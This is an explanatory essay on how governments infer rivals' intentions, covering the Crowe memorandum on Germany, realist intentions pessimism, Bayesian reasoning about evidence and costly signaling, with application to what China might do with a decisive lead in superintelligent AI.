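# Inferring a Rival State's Future Intentions from Its Present Behavior, and the Case of China and Superintelligent AI

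## What it means to infer a state's intentions

Inferring a state's intentions means working out what its government plans to do, especially with armed force, from what outsiders can see, such as the weapons it buys, the treaties it signs, and how it deals with its neighbors. Foreign ministries and intelligence services do this every day, and scholars of international relations have argued for decades about how well anyone can do it. "State" here is shorthand for the people who govern a country, since the country itself has no intentions. Those people may disagree about what it will do.

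### Two readings of Germany

In January 1907 Eyre Crowe, an official at the British Foreign Office, completed a long secret paper on Germany for the Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey. *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (Crowe, 1907) reviewed twenty years of quarrels over African colonies, Pacific islands and Chinese ports. Crowe found that Britain had made repeated concessions and that none had won lasting friendship. He likened Germany to a professional blackmailer, who takes his payment, keeps quiet for a while and comes back with a higher demand.

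Thomas Sanderson had been the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office from 1894 to 1906 and knew many of these quarrels at first hand. His successor lent him a copy of the paper, and Sanderson wrote a rebuttal. He did not dispute that German diplomacy was rude and often devious, but he attributed this to Germany's situation. The German Empire was only thirty-five years old, fresh from victory, impatient for recognition, and insecure between two powerful and discontented neighbors. He added that Germany had taken far less territory than Britain since 1871. He thought the British Empire must look, to a foreigner reading the British press, like a sprawling giant with gouty fingers and toes who screams whenever anyone comes near.

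Crowe and Sanderson were both well informed, but they explained Germany's behavior over Morocco very differently. In 1904 Britain and France settled their colonial disputes in an agreement that promised France British diplomatic support in Morocco. The German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told his parliament that Germany had no reason to fear for its interests there. A year later Germany was threatening France over Morocco. Crowe thought Morocco was a pretext and that Germany wanted to break up the new friendship between Britain and France while France's ally Russia was losing a war to Japan. Sanderson thought Bülow's speech had invited France to consult Germany. In his view, the French foreign minister ignored the invitation and worked to isolate Germany, which understandably made the Germans furious. Sanderson granted that they also hoped to pull Britain and France apart.

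Crowe was less certain of Germany's intentions than his comparison of it to a blackmailer suggests. He set out two theories that could each explain the facts. In the first, Germany was aiming at political hegemony and mastery of the sea, and would in the end threaten Britain's existence. In the second, it had no such plan and was promoting its trade, culture and influence wherever it saw an opening. He also pointed out a flaw in the first theory. A government that meant to overthrow Britain would have tried to keep Britain friendly until its fleet was ready, and Germany had not.

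He then argued that a British government did not have to decide whether German expansion was planned. Unplanned expansion could become planned at any stage, and a Germany that had become dominant without planning to would be as dangerous as one that had planned it. In either case, he thought Britain should leave German trade and even German shipbuilding alone, let Germany see that Britain would lay down two ships for every German one, and make no more concessions without getting something in return.

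The outbreak of war in 1914 made the paper look prophetic. In March 1917, Lord Robert Cecil praised it in the House of Commons as "extremely able" and spoke of the grave dangers that German policy had posed (Hansard 1917). But the political scientist Sebastian Rosato wrote in a 2015 *International Security* policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, that scholars with archives and hindsight still debated whether Imperial Germany had sought security or hegemony.

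### One fleet, several intentions

In that brief, Rosato uses "intentions" for a state's plans about the threat or use of force over the medium to long term. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Jervis 1968) uses the word more loosely, for the ways in which a state "feels it will act" across a wide range of future contingencies, and adds that these are usually not worked-out plans. The two can be combined by defining an intention as what a state plans to do under given circumstances, above all whether it plans to threaten or use force. The circumstances matter because most governments that plan to attack would do so only under certain conditions, such as if a province secedes, an ally's defenses collapse, or they think they are about to be attacked.

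Suppose a state with a long coastline starts to build a blue-water navy, a fleet that can fight far from home. The ships give the state a capability, which is what it is able to do, whatever it plans. Rivals can count the ships in satellite photographs. The state also has an interest in the sea because its food and oil arrive that way and a blockade would hurt it, whether or not the current government thinks much about this. Its motive is whatever moves the government to build, perhaps fear of a blockade or a wish to rule more territory. Game theorists include motives in a state's *type*, their word for its hidden characteristics, such as how much it values expansion. The state's strategy is how the government connects means to ends, for instance by building enough submarines to deter foreign fleets from coming within range.

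The intention is what the government would use the ships for, and when. It might mean to escort tankers, break a blockade if a rival imposes one, invade a neighbor and stop that neighbor's distant ally from rescuing it, or seize islands on the far side of the ocean. All of these plans begin with the same ships in the same dockyards. Jervis compared such cases to looking at a ball with one eye. A golf ball close by, a baseball further off and a basketball further still can form the same image on the retina, and without other clues the observer cannot tell which one is there. He wrote that this is rare in vision but frequent in international relations.

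Official documents often leave a state's intentions ambiguous. The Chinese Communist Party has said that its armed forces will be "world-class forces" by the middle of the century. The Asan Forum's *Deciphering China's Intentions* discusses several possible meanings, including a military with the most modern equipment, one that could beat the United States in a regional war, and one that could operate all over the world. Senior party officials themselves may not know which of these they mean.

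Even if a rival could be sure of a state's motive, that would not settle what the state intends to do. As Rosato points out in the International Security brief, a state that wants only security may plan to get it by peaceful means or by eliminating its rivals. The state building a navy might be terrified of a blockade and therefore plan to sink its rival's fleet in port. A government that wants territory might have no plan to fight anyone for the next twenty years, because it expects to lose.

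### Fear and greed

A state with no aggressive intentions may still build an ocean-going fleet. The usual explanation starts from anarchy, which in this field means the absence of any authority above states that could protect them or enforce their promises, rather than disorder. A government that fears a blockade has no higher authority to turn to, so it builds warships. Its neighbor, which also depends on imported food, now faces a fleet that could cut off its supplies, so it builds warships too. The first state ends up with a bigger navy but is no safer than before. This is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to be safer make others less safe, so they respond in kind.

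In 1907 Crowe wrote that Britain, an island with overseas colonies and imported food, could survive as an independent power only if it had the stronger navy. On that premise, a large German fleet was a danger whatever the Germans meant to do with it.

A *security seeker* is a state that wants to keep what it has and would not attack if it felt safe. A *greedy state* would expand even if it felt safe. The technical term "greedy" covers governments that expand for glory or ideology as well as those that want land or money. The Germany of the grand design would be a greedy state. Sanderson's Germany is harder to classify, because he thought insecurity explained much of its behavior but also expected it to keep wanting colonies. Real governments are often mixed in this way, so the two labels are best read as the ends of a scale.

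The distinction between security-seeking and greedy states matters because a policy that works with one can fail with the other. Reassurance can calm a security seeker, but a greedy state will exploit it. Firmness can deter a greedy state but may frighten a security seeker into arming faster. This weakens the claim that Britain need not choose between theories of Germany. Crowe was right that a dominant Germany would have been dangerous however it got there, and that plans can change. But whether his policy was a low-risk precaution or a provocation depended on whether Germany was greedy or sought security. Sanderson saw the risk of provocation, writing that it would be a misfortune if Germany came to believe that it would meet British opposition wherever it tried to expand.

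Some arms races between rivals come from real conflicts of aims rather than from the security dilemma. Robert Jervis did more than most to make the concept of the security dilemma famous, yet he argued that it did not cause the Cold War, as Gavin recalls with some astonishment in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*.

### When evidence counts

An analyst who wants to know whether the navy builder is greedy will naturally ask whether a greedy state would build such a navy. It would. That settles very little, because a security seeker might have built it too. The measure that captures this is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. With *E* for the evidence:

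$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{greedy})}{P(E \mid \text{security seeker})}$$

The top line is the probability of seeing the evidence if the state is greedy, and the bottom line the probability of seeing it if the state is a security seeker. To update a belief, multiply the odds by the ratio:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

As an invented example, suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that the builder is greedy, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks that 90 percent of greedy states in its position would build the navy, and 80 percent of security seekers. The ratio is about 1.1, which raises the chance that the builder is greedy from 20 percent to 22. If the state instead seized some weakly defended islands far from its shipping routes, which she thinks 60 percent of greedy states and only 10 percent of security seekers would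 do, the ratio would be 6 and the chance would rise from 20 percent to 60. Evidence supports a hypothesis only if it is less probable under the rival hypothesis. If it is equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and her estimate stays the same, however alarming the evidence looks. A ratio below 1 lowers her estimate.

The 1907 paper has examples of each kind. Crowe treated the German fleet as apparent evidence of the grand design, but three pages later he conceded that Germany would be wise to build the strongest navy it could afford on either theory, which brings the ratio back to about 1. He also remarked that a government with such a design would have stayed on good terms with Britain. That gives German bluster a ratio below 1, because bluster is less likely if there was a design. He thought peaceful assurances were inconclusive either way, since governments with ambitions against their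 neighbors do not usually announce them.

Crowe relied most on the accumulation of evidence. He allowed that no single boast by the Kaiser proved much, but thought that together they confirmed his impression of Germany. Weak evidence can add up this way if the pieces are independent. Ten independent facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, multiply the odds by about 2.6. But Sanderson thought that the German Foreign Office had a habit, in any negotiation, of showing how disagreeable it could be if it did not get its way. If so, twenty years of unpleasant incidents were largely repeated observations of a single fact about German diplomatic manners.

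Two people can read the same documents, reason well, and still disagree about a state's intentions. They may have started with different estimates of how likely the state was to be hostile, or they may disagree about what a harmless state would have done in the same position. Writing about the Cold War, Jervis argued that it is logical for someone who already believes the Russians are aggressive to be suspicious of their moves.

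### Present plans, later plans and untried powers

Arguments about rivals often mix three questions: what a state building a navy plans to do with it now, what it will plan to do in fifteen years, and what it would do with a navy that all the others together could not beat. Crowe moved freely among these questions, from Frederick the Great's conquests to the diplomacy of his own day to a future German "universal preponderance".

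Somebody holds a state's present plans, so they at least exist and a spy or a defector might reveal them. Scholars dispute whether rivals can usually discover them. Rosato (2015) argues in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a state's domestic character nor its behavior is a reliable guide, and Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) replied in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

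A state's later plans do not exist yet, so nobody can steal them. New leaders may bring new ideas, or the same leaders may reconsider when the balance of power or the available technology changes. Lord Fitzmaurice, a junior minister who read the 1907 paper, thought it made too little of the Kaiser's restless personality. He noted that if that one factor changed, the whole situation would change in a moment.

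What a state would do with powers it has never used is another kind of unknown, because the situation may never arise and the government itself may not know the answer. Jervis noted that an actor may not know how it will act under given conditions, but he set the problem aside.

The question about China and artificial intelligence is of this last sort. Superintelligent AI is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all mental work, from scientific research to war planning. A government that had it well before anyone else might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that the government could get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. The Chinese government censors, watches and imprisons its critics at home, and some people conclude that it would use such a lead to do something similar to everyone else. The question is whether its conduct at home shows that.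 One can also ask how a government in Washington would use the same lead, and what in its present conduct would count as evidence.

Predicting what China would do with the advantage superintelligent AI could give it is harder than predicting whether it plans to attack Taiwan or what its next leader will want. No state has ever held such an advantage over all the others at once, so there is no record of how one would behave. A source inside the Politburo, the party's top leadership, could report what its members say they would do, but they might be sincere and wrong. China's present conduct abroad is limited evidence because other countries can still resist it. A greedy government that expects resistance may leave its neighbors alone, and so may a government with no ambitions, so this restraint has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and does little to distinguish them. People who fear the worst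 therefore look at how the Chinese government treats its own citizens, who cannot resist it. That inference depends on whether the government would treat foreigners the same way.

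## The realist claim that great powers cannot know each other's intentions

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, is the best-known defender of the view that states cannot know what their rivals intend. He is a realist, which in this field means that he explains what states do mainly by their need for power and security. His book *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) starts from the assumptions that no authority stands above states, that all great powers have some ability to attack others, that states can never be certain about each other's intentions, that they want to survive, and that they are rational, meaning that they calculate strategically. He went through these five assumptions in *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), an interview with the scholars Ken Booth, Nicholas Wheeler and Michael Williams.

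### From uncertainty to competition

Kenneth Waltz, whose 1979 book revived realism in American universities, thought that anarchy and the wish to survive were enough to make states compete. In the second part of *Conversations in International Relations* (2006), Mearsheimer disagrees. He argues that if states want only to survive, none has a reason to attack another, so none has a reason to be afraid. He cites the political scientist Randall Schweller's remark that security would mean nothing in a world that had never known crime. In Mearsheimer's view, states compete only if they think another state is, or might become, an aggressor. He told his interviewers that they would deal his theory a mortal blow if they could show that states can communicate their intentions.

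Mearsheimer argues that a state uncertain of its neighbors' intentions cannot rule out that one will attack it someday, and that it would then have nobody to call for help. He names this the 911 problem, after the American emergency number. The state is safest if it is so strong that nobody dares to attack it. Every state can work this out, so even those with no wish to conquer anyone try to gain power at the expense of the others. The ideal would be hegemony, or dominance over all other states. Since oceans make it very hard to dominate the whole world, a great power settles for dominating its own region and tries to stop any other from doing the same elsewhere. Mearsheimer still holds this view. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) he calls great-power competition endemic, and a summary by the magazine India's World quotes him as writing that states in anarchy "have no choice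 but to compete".

The assumption that great powers cannot know each other's intentions explains why they are afraid, but it does not show that gaining more power is the best response. Waltz, who also thought the world was dangerous, rejected that conclusion because he expected other great powers to join forces against any state that became too strong. Slenzok (2025), in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism?*, points out that four of the five bids for regional hegemony that Mearsheimer discusses ended in disaster for the state that made them. Napoleon's France, Germany (twice) and Japan failed, and only the United States succeeded, against weak neighbors. A state that cared about survival above everything might conclude from that record that a strong defense is enough.

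Mearsheimer also makes much stronger claims about uncertainty in some places than in others. In his list of assumptions, states can never be certain of others' intentions, which is hard to dispute. Elsewhere in the interview he calls future intentions "simply unknowable", and in a passage from the 2001 book that Slenzok quotes, he writes that states "must make worst-case assumptions". Canadians, for example, cannot be certain that the United States will not invade them, but they have a very good idea that it will not, and their government would be foolish to plan as if it will. Slenzok adds that the theory requires states to know something about each other, because Mearsheimer defines rational states as ones that consider other states' preferences and likely reactions. He reports that another critic, Shiping Tang, treats the worst-case rule as a sixth assumption that does not follow from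 the other five.

Mearsheimer can explain why Canadians don't fear an American invasion without assuming that they know American intentions. He thinks nationalism makes conquest less worthwhile because an occupied people resists. That may well be part of why Canadians feel safe, but it also gives them reason to think that Americans don't plan to invade, so it is evidence about intentions too.

### Rosato's argument, step by step

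Mearsheimer assumes that states cannot be certain of each other's intentions. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, set out to prove the stronger claim that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that others mean them no harm. He developed this theory, intentions pessimism, in his 2014/15 article and his 2021 book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics*.

He first argues that intentions are private. In the International Security brief based on his article, he notes that even in an open democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival. They want to keep the plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if asked.

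States do sometimes discover a rival's secret intentions, though. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance in case the United States entered the First World War. British codebreakers read the message and passed it on, giving the American government written evidence of a German intention. Documents can also mislead. Between the world wars American officers drew up War Plan Red, for a war against the British Empire that no president meant to start, and a British spy who stole it would have learned little about American policy. Besides, a stolen document can reveal a planned attack, but no document can rule one out. Espionage is therefore better at revealing hostile intentions than at confirming peaceful ones, which supports Rosato, because his claim is about confidence in peace.

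Outsiders who cannot see a state's plans can still look for signs of them. Rosato considers the state's declarations, its interests and its past actions.

Declarations are the easiest evidence to dismiss, since aggressors and peaceful states both say they want peace, but scholars of China still argue about them. In *What Does China Want?*, David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan read official Chinese statements as evidence that China's aims have stayed the same. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026) replied that even if the aims are constant, China takes more risks and operates at a faster tempo as its capabilities grow.

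Rosato's point about interests, that a security seeker may plan to eliminate its rivals, shows only that some security seekers plan attacks. A state's motive would be useless as a guide to its intentions only if security seekers planned attacks as often as greedy states do, and Rosato gives no reason to think they do. If a fifth of security seekers and half of greedy states planned to attack a given neighbor, that neighbor could judge its risk of attack a good deal better by learning a state's motive.

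Rosato writes that past actions are a good guide only if the same leader with the same goals is acting in the same domestic and international conditions, and that conditions always change. He thinks this makes future intentions even harder to know than present ones. By that standard nobody could learn anything from history, since no two situations are identical. Only changes that bear on the use of force matter, which probably includes a military coup but not a new finance minister.

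He also doubts that joining international institutions reveals peaceful intentions. The Concert of Europe, the League of Nations and the United Nations, he says, did not require members to renounce force explicitly and did not let them punish rule breakers. The first claim is too strong for the United Nations. Article 2 of its Charter obliges members to refrain from the threat or use of force against other states, although another article preserves the right of self-defense. His point about punishment is stronger, since the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto action against themselves. Because membership constrains a great power so little, it is weak evidence of how that power will behave.

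Rosato then argues that states have reasons to hide their intentions. An aggressor wants to seem harmless so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may want to seem dangerous so that predators leave it alone. He is right that this blurs the evidence, but peaceful states also have a reason to be understood, because a frightened neighbor arms. In *Offsetting Uncertainty*, Haynes and Yoder built a formal model of disputes in which what counts as cooperative depends on the preferences of the state observing it. They found that when both sides are uncertain about each other, each has more reason to be honest. The intuition is that a state cannot easily fake the behavior its rival would like if it does not know what the rival would like.

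Optimists can grant that each sign of a state's intentions is weak and reply that many weak signs together are strong evidence. Rosato disagrees. His chapter *Against Optimism* finds six arguments of this kind logically and empirically flawed. He would be right if each clue had a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it was equally probable from a security seeker and a greedy state, because any number of such clues would leave an observer's estimate unchanged. But if each clue were 1.3 times as probable from a security seeker, ten independent clues would cut the estimated probability that the state is greedy from 20 percent to below 2 percent.

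The clues may not be independent, as with Crowe's list of German incidents. A government that wants to look peaceful can write the speeches, sign the treaties and arrange the friendly visits, so these may all reflect one decision. Clues it cannot easily arrange, such as its army's stocks of fuel and ammunition, are better evidence. Rosato needs to show that all the clues available to great powers are either worthless individually or tied together in this way. He makes a good case for many of them, but not for all.

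### Britain and the United States, 1895 to 1906

Rosato tested his theory on cases that seem to contradict it, in which two great powers supposedly came to trust each other. His book covers five such cases, from Bismarck's dealings with Russia to the end of the Cold War. One is the "great rapprochement" between Britain and the United States, which began with a crisis.

In 1895 Britain and Venezuela disputed the border of British Guiana. Richard Olney, the American secretary of state, told London that the United States was "practically sovereign on this continent" and wanted arbitration. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused. In December President Grover Cleveland asked Congress to fund a commission to determine the border, and said the United States should resist if Britain took land beyond it. Salisbury could read all this in the newspapers, but he could not tell how much Cleveland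 meant for American voters and how much for Britain. In January 1896 he wrote to his chancellor of the exchequer that war with America, though not that year, had become more than a possibility, and that the naval budget should allow for it. Britain then accepted arbitration, which awarded it most of the disputed land in 1899.

When the United States went to war with Spain in 1898, Britain stayed neutral in a way that Americans found friendly. According to Burton's *Theodore Roosevelt and the Special Relationship with Britain*, this was when Roosevelt came to see the value of British friendship, three years before he became president. The Americans knew how Britain had behaved, but they could not know whether it had acted from goodwill or because it was short of friends while at odds with Russia, France and Germany.

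An old treaty barred both Britain and the United States from taking exclusive control of a canal across Central America. Britain gave up that safeguard in the Hay-Pauncefote Treaty of 1901. British naval officers understood that such a canal would let the American navy move quickly between the Atlantic and the Pacific in any war, including one against Britain. Lord Selborne, the minister in charge of the Royal Navy, wrote that year that the Americans could afford a bigger fleet than Britain's and that he would never quarrel with them if he could avoid it.

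As president, Roosevelt sent troops towards the disputed border between Alaska and Canada and let the British know that he would draw the line himself if the tribunal set up to settle it could not agree. In October 1903 the British judge on the tribunal voted with the three Americans, and the two Canadians refused to sign. In East Asia, Britain had hoped for American help against Russian expansion in China. It got no commitment and allied with Japan in 1902.

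Rosato concludes that the two governments were acutely uncertain about each other in all these episodes, and that they competed for security in the Western Hemisphere until Britain stopped competing between 1904 and 1906. In those years Britain cut its naval presence in American waters and handed its last garrisons in Canada to the Canadians. According to Irfan's (2023) review of the book, *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics*, Rosato argues that Britain withdrew because it was short of resources, not because it trusted the United States.

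Salisbury's and Selborne's letters fit Rosato's account well. British ministers worried about American power and did not write as if they were sure how Americans would use it. Britain's withdrawal is harder to interpret, because Britain would have withdrawn either if it trusted the Americans or if it could no longer compete with them. *Surrendering supremacy in the Western Hemisphere Anglo-American relations, 1895-1905* dates the start of Anglo-American friendship to the canal treaty and the Alaskan settlement, but also describes Britain as overextended and weaker than the United States in the region.

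Where Britain sent its ships should help to separate the two explanations. The Royal Navy was short of ships everywhere and concentrated them near home, increasingly with Germany in mind. Ministers who thought the United States as likely to attack as Germany would have hesitated to leave Canada so exposed. But Canada was very hard to defend whatever Britain spent, and Germany was much closer. Irfan makes a similar point about distance, and Mearsheimer too attributes the absence of an Anglo-American war in this period to the ocean. The withdrawal is probably only weak evidence that British ministers thought the United States less likely to be hostile than Germany.

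During the twenty years of concessions to Germany that Crowe complained of in 1907, Britain also gave way to the United States over Venezuela, the canal and Alaska. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* calls all three complete diplomatic victories for the Americans and finds that they caused little resentment in Britain. Olney's note was at least as rude as anything from Berlin. Since similar American demands did not prompt Crowe's comparison of Germany to a blackmailer, it is hard to see how German demands alone could justify it. British officials must have relied on something else, such as distance, the German fleet, or a sense of kinship with Americans.

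### Acting on probabilities

Even if Rosato is right that the British were never confident about American intentions, it does not follow that they should have competed harder. People often act sensibly without confidence, as when they lend money or cross a road, by weighing how likely a bad outcome is and how bad it would be.

Four scholars replied to Rosato in *International Security* in the winter of 2015/16 (Glaser and colleagues). Two of them, Mark Haas and John Owen, work on how ideology and regime type shape relations between states. The other two, Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, had already developed theories in which a state can cooperate while still in doubt about its rival. In Kydd's book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), trust is an estimate of how likely the other side is to return cooperation. A state cooperates if this estimate is above a minimum that depends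 on what the state could gain and lose.

A simplified version shows how this works. Call the probability that the rival is greedy *q*. Compared with competing, cooperation brings a gain *G* if the rival is a security seeker, because both sides avoid an arms race, and a loss *L* if the rival is greedy and takes advantage. Cooperation is the better bet when

$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad q < \frac{G}{G+L}$$

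If a state would lose nine times as much by cooperating with a greedy rival as it would gain by cooperating with one that isn't greedy, it should cooperate as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is greedy is below 10 percent. If the loss is ninety-nine times the gain, the threshold falls to 1 percent. A government that puts the chance at 5 percent should cooperate in the first case and compete in the second, although its evidence about the rival is the same in both.

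Rosato kept his position in his 2021 book, which holds that almost no great power can trust another. In the brief, he argues that this leads to competition because states that are uncertain about a rival's intentions see any unfavorable shift in military power as threatening. This divides states into the confident and the uncertain. A government that sees a 3 percent chance of hostility falls into the same group as one that sees a 60 percent chance, though there is no reason to expect them to behave alike. Rosato could reply that the stakes between great powers are so high that 3 percent is already too much. That may sometimes be true, but then the competition comes from the stakes and not from uncertainty alone, and what a government learns about its rival still matters whenever it moves the estimate past the level of risk the government will accept.

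Glaser goes further and argues that uncertainty can favor cooperation. His article *Realists as Optimists* appeared in 1994/95, several years before Mearsheimer's book, and he later developed the argument into a full theory. As Copeland (2011) summarizes it, a state's best strategy depends on material factors such as relative power and whether attack or defense has the advantage, on what leaders know about their adversaries' motives, and on the state's own motives. A state that was certain its rival was greedy would gain little from restraint. If it is unsure, it has to allow for a security dilemma, in which its own buildup would only make its rival more dangerous. In the formula, this makes *G* larger. If an unnecessary arms race would be as bad as being exploited, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and a state that is quite suspicious of its rival should still prefer to cooperate.

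Offensive realists, as Mearsheimer's side calls itself, have two replies. The first is that cooperation exposes a state to exploitation, so its leaders will not risk it. Ramsay's *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* presents the dispute in these terms, with Mearsheimer holding that fear of a rival's intentions may keep even two security seekers from cooperating, and Glaser questioning whether anarchy and uncertainty have that effect. The formula allows for both outcomes, depending on the values entered. The second reply, which Mearsheimer makes in an article on Glaser's theory, is that the theory is normative and not explanatory. It tells states what they should do, and states may not do it. This objection matters if the aim is to predict the next fifty years, but much less to a government deciding how it should treat a rival.

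### Confident readings of hostility

Rosato concludes that great powers cannot be confident that others have benign intentions, but nearly all of his reasons apply equally to confidence that a rival is hostile. If states keep their plans secret, they hide hostile plans as well as peaceful ones. If peaceful states sometimes act tough to deter attackers, as Rosato says they do, then toughness does not show that a state is an aggressor. And if a change of leaders or circumstances can alter a state's intentions, a hostile state can become peaceful. Someone who accepts these arguments cannot confidently say that Beijing plans to dominate Asia or that Washington plans to overthrow the Chinese government.

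An invasion shows more clearly that a state was willing to attack its neighbor than any number of peaceful years can show that a state never will. But it is weaker evidence than it seems of what the invader plans for other countries, since the invader may have acted out of fear or for reasons specific to that neighbor. Before an attack, when judging a state's intentions matters most, confidence that it is hostile is about as well founded as confidence that it is peaceful.

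Mearsheimer did not always hold to this claim. In a 2004 interview, asked whether Iran and North Korea wanted nuclear weapons because they were unsure what the United States intended, he replied that there was no uncertainty and that the Bush administration certainly had them in its crosshairs. He had reasonable grounds, since the president had named both countries as part of an "axis of evil" and had just invaded Iraq, the third. But if Iran could be certain about American intentions from speeches and past actions, then these are sometimes good evidence, and other governments may use them to reach reassuring conclusions as well as alarming ones.

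Pessimists could fairly reply that a state can decide to compete without believing its rival is hostile, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. On this view, a state that doesn't know its rival's intentions should plan for the worst, because misplaced trust could destroy it, while misplaced suspicion would only waste money and some opportunities. This position would become inconsistent only if pessimists treated the worst case as a finding about the rival, because they cannot claim to know that "China intends to dominate us" if they also hold that "we cannot know what China intends."

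The policy still needs defending, and Slenzok thinks its defenders tacitly assume that survival outweighs everything else. In the formula, this makes *L* infinite. The threshold drops to zero, and no evidence about a rival, however good, could justify cooperating with it. But competition can also end in destruction, particularly between states with nuclear weapons. Rosato himself says that competition sets off spirals that may lead to arms races, crises and possibly war. If both competing and cooperating could destroy a state that cares only about survival, it has to ask which is less likely to do so.

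Mearsheimer reasons this way when he considers actual cases. He opposed invading Iraq in 2003, although he granted that nobody could be certain about the future and would have preferred an Iraq without nuclear weapons. In the interview he said he had weighed costs and benefits and found containing Saddam Hussein far better than preventive war. He said the same calculation applied to the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War. This is sensible, but it differs from assuming the worst and acting on it. Rosato has been selective too. With John Schuessler, he proposed that the United States build up its forces and alliances against great powers and strategically important minor ones, and ignore minor powers elsewhere. A critic in The National Interest's *Realism and Foreign Policy Strategies* replied that the premises of structural realism, including uncertain intentions, cannot produce one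 prescription for all great powers.

To choose between competing and holding back, a pessimist must therefore estimate how dangerous competition would be. That depends partly on weapons and geography, which outsiders can observe. It also depends on whether the rival would back down under pressure or arm faster, which depends in turn on whether it is greedy or a security seeker. So a government that competes because it cannot know its rival's intentions is still relying on a guess about them.

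## Costly signals and what they can reveal

Governments can improve their guesses about a rival by watching for behavior that a hostile state would find hard to imitate. Robert Jervis worked out this idea in his first book, *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to the profile *Robert Jervis*, published in a journal of the American Political Science Association, he took Erving Goffman's sociology of how people manage the impressions they make and applied it to Thomas Schelling's work on threats and bargaining.

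### Signals and indices

Jervis defines a signal as an act or statement meant to influence what others believe about the sender. Examples include an ambassador's promise and the recall of an ambassador, which expresses displeasure only because diplomats agree that it does. A lying government can do either as easily as a sincere one. He defines an index as behavior that observers believe to be tied to a state's real characteristics and hard to fake. An army's fuel stocks are an index of how far it could advance next month, because its tanks cannot run without fuel.

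Building civilian shelters is an index of whether a government expects war, not of whether it wants one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) notes that Carl Spaatz, a former chief of staff of the US Air Force, considered shelter building one of the most significant indicators of Soviet intentions. Shelters are expensive, and a government that expected a nuclear war would want its people to survive it. But it would build them whether it was planning to start the war or was afraid of an American attack.

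Observers can also be wrong about how hard an index is to fake. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, German intelligence used radio traffic to work out where Allied troops were. The Allies knew this, so they broadcast fake messages from a largely fictitious army group in southeast England. Any index becomes less reliable once the other side knows it is being watched.

Later scholars use "signal" more broadly than Jervis did. Their "costly signals" are meant for an audience, like his signals, but are hard for the wrong kind of state to fake, like his indices.

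### Why talk is usually cheap

Cheap talk means statements that require no sacrifice to make, whether true or false, such as declarations of peaceful intent. These declarations are uninformative because a greedy state and a security seeker both want the listener to believe them. Cheap talk works well when speaker and listener want the same outcome. For example, a ship's captain who radios that he will pass to starboard has no reason to lie, because he also wants to avoid a collision.

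Words can carry information even between rivals if saying them is risky. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Robert Trager analyzes purely verbal threats. A government that threatens another over one issue may damage the whole relationship, because the other side may start to treat it as an enemy. A government that cares little about the issue has a reason to keep quiet, so a threat suggests that the government making it cares a good deal. Assurances reveal less in this way, because a false one brings no such reaction until someone discovers it was false.

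### What a signal has to cost

A government usually has to take some costly action to make an assurance believable. The economist Michael Spence explained the basic logic in 1973. He showed that employers could treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if students learned nothing useful at university, provided that less able students found the degree harder to get.

The same logic applies to states. Let *V* be what the trust of its neighbors is worth to a state, *c<sub>S</sub>* what some act would cost a security seeker, and *c<sub>G</sub>* what it would cost a greedy state. The act separates the two types if

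$$c_S < V < c_G$$

Suppose a state can earn its neighbors' trust by making a large cut in its army. Trust is worth 10 to either a security seeker or a greedy state, because its neighbors will then trade with it more and arm against it less. A security seeker loses 4 by making the cut, since its borders become a little less safe. A greedy state loses 15, because it gives up the conquest it was hoping for. The security seeker therefore gains 6 overall, while the greedy state would lose 5. Only the security seeker makes the cut, so a neighbor who sees it can conclude that the state is not greedy.

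If the cut costs both types of state 4, both make it and the neighbor learns nothing. If it costs both 15, neither makes it and the neighbor again learns nothing. Observers therefore have to judge a concession by how costly it would have been for a state of the other type, not by how costly it was for the state that made it.

This example is too simple in assuming that only greedy states refuse to cut. Some security seekers are too frightened of their neighbors to disarm, and some greedy states are patient enough to make the cut and put off a conquest for ten years. Either choice is therefore useful evidence of a state's motives, but far from proof. Suppose half of all security seekers make the cut and a fifth of greedy states do. The likelihood ratio for a cut, comparing greedy states with security seekers, is then 0.4, which lowers an estimated 20 percent chance that the state is greedy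 to 9 percent. Refusing to cut has a ratio of 1.6 and raises the estimate to 29 percent.

Trust may also be worth more to a greedy state than to a security seeker, because the greedy state could use it to attack neighbors who have lowered their guard. If the greedy state loses 15 by making the cut but gains 20 from being trusted, it will make the cut. The more it stands to gain, the more it will give up to look harmless. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) treats this as a serious obstacle for a United States trying to reassure rivals that it would not exploit a decisive lead in AI.

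### Showing resolve and showing restraint

Most research on costly signals is about threats. In a crisis, a government wants to show resolve, meaning that it would fight rather than back down, and its rival wants to know whether it is bluffing. Reassurance addresses a different question, which is whether the state would leave its rival alone if the rival became less vigilant.

Acts that show resolve often reveal nothing about greed, and they can make reassurance harder. Mobilizing to protect a border province shows that a government cares about the province, but a frightened security seeker and a state planning an invasion might both mobilize. Laying down two British ships for every German one, as Crowe proposed, would have shown resolve but done nothing to persuade a nervous German that Britain was content to let Germany grow.

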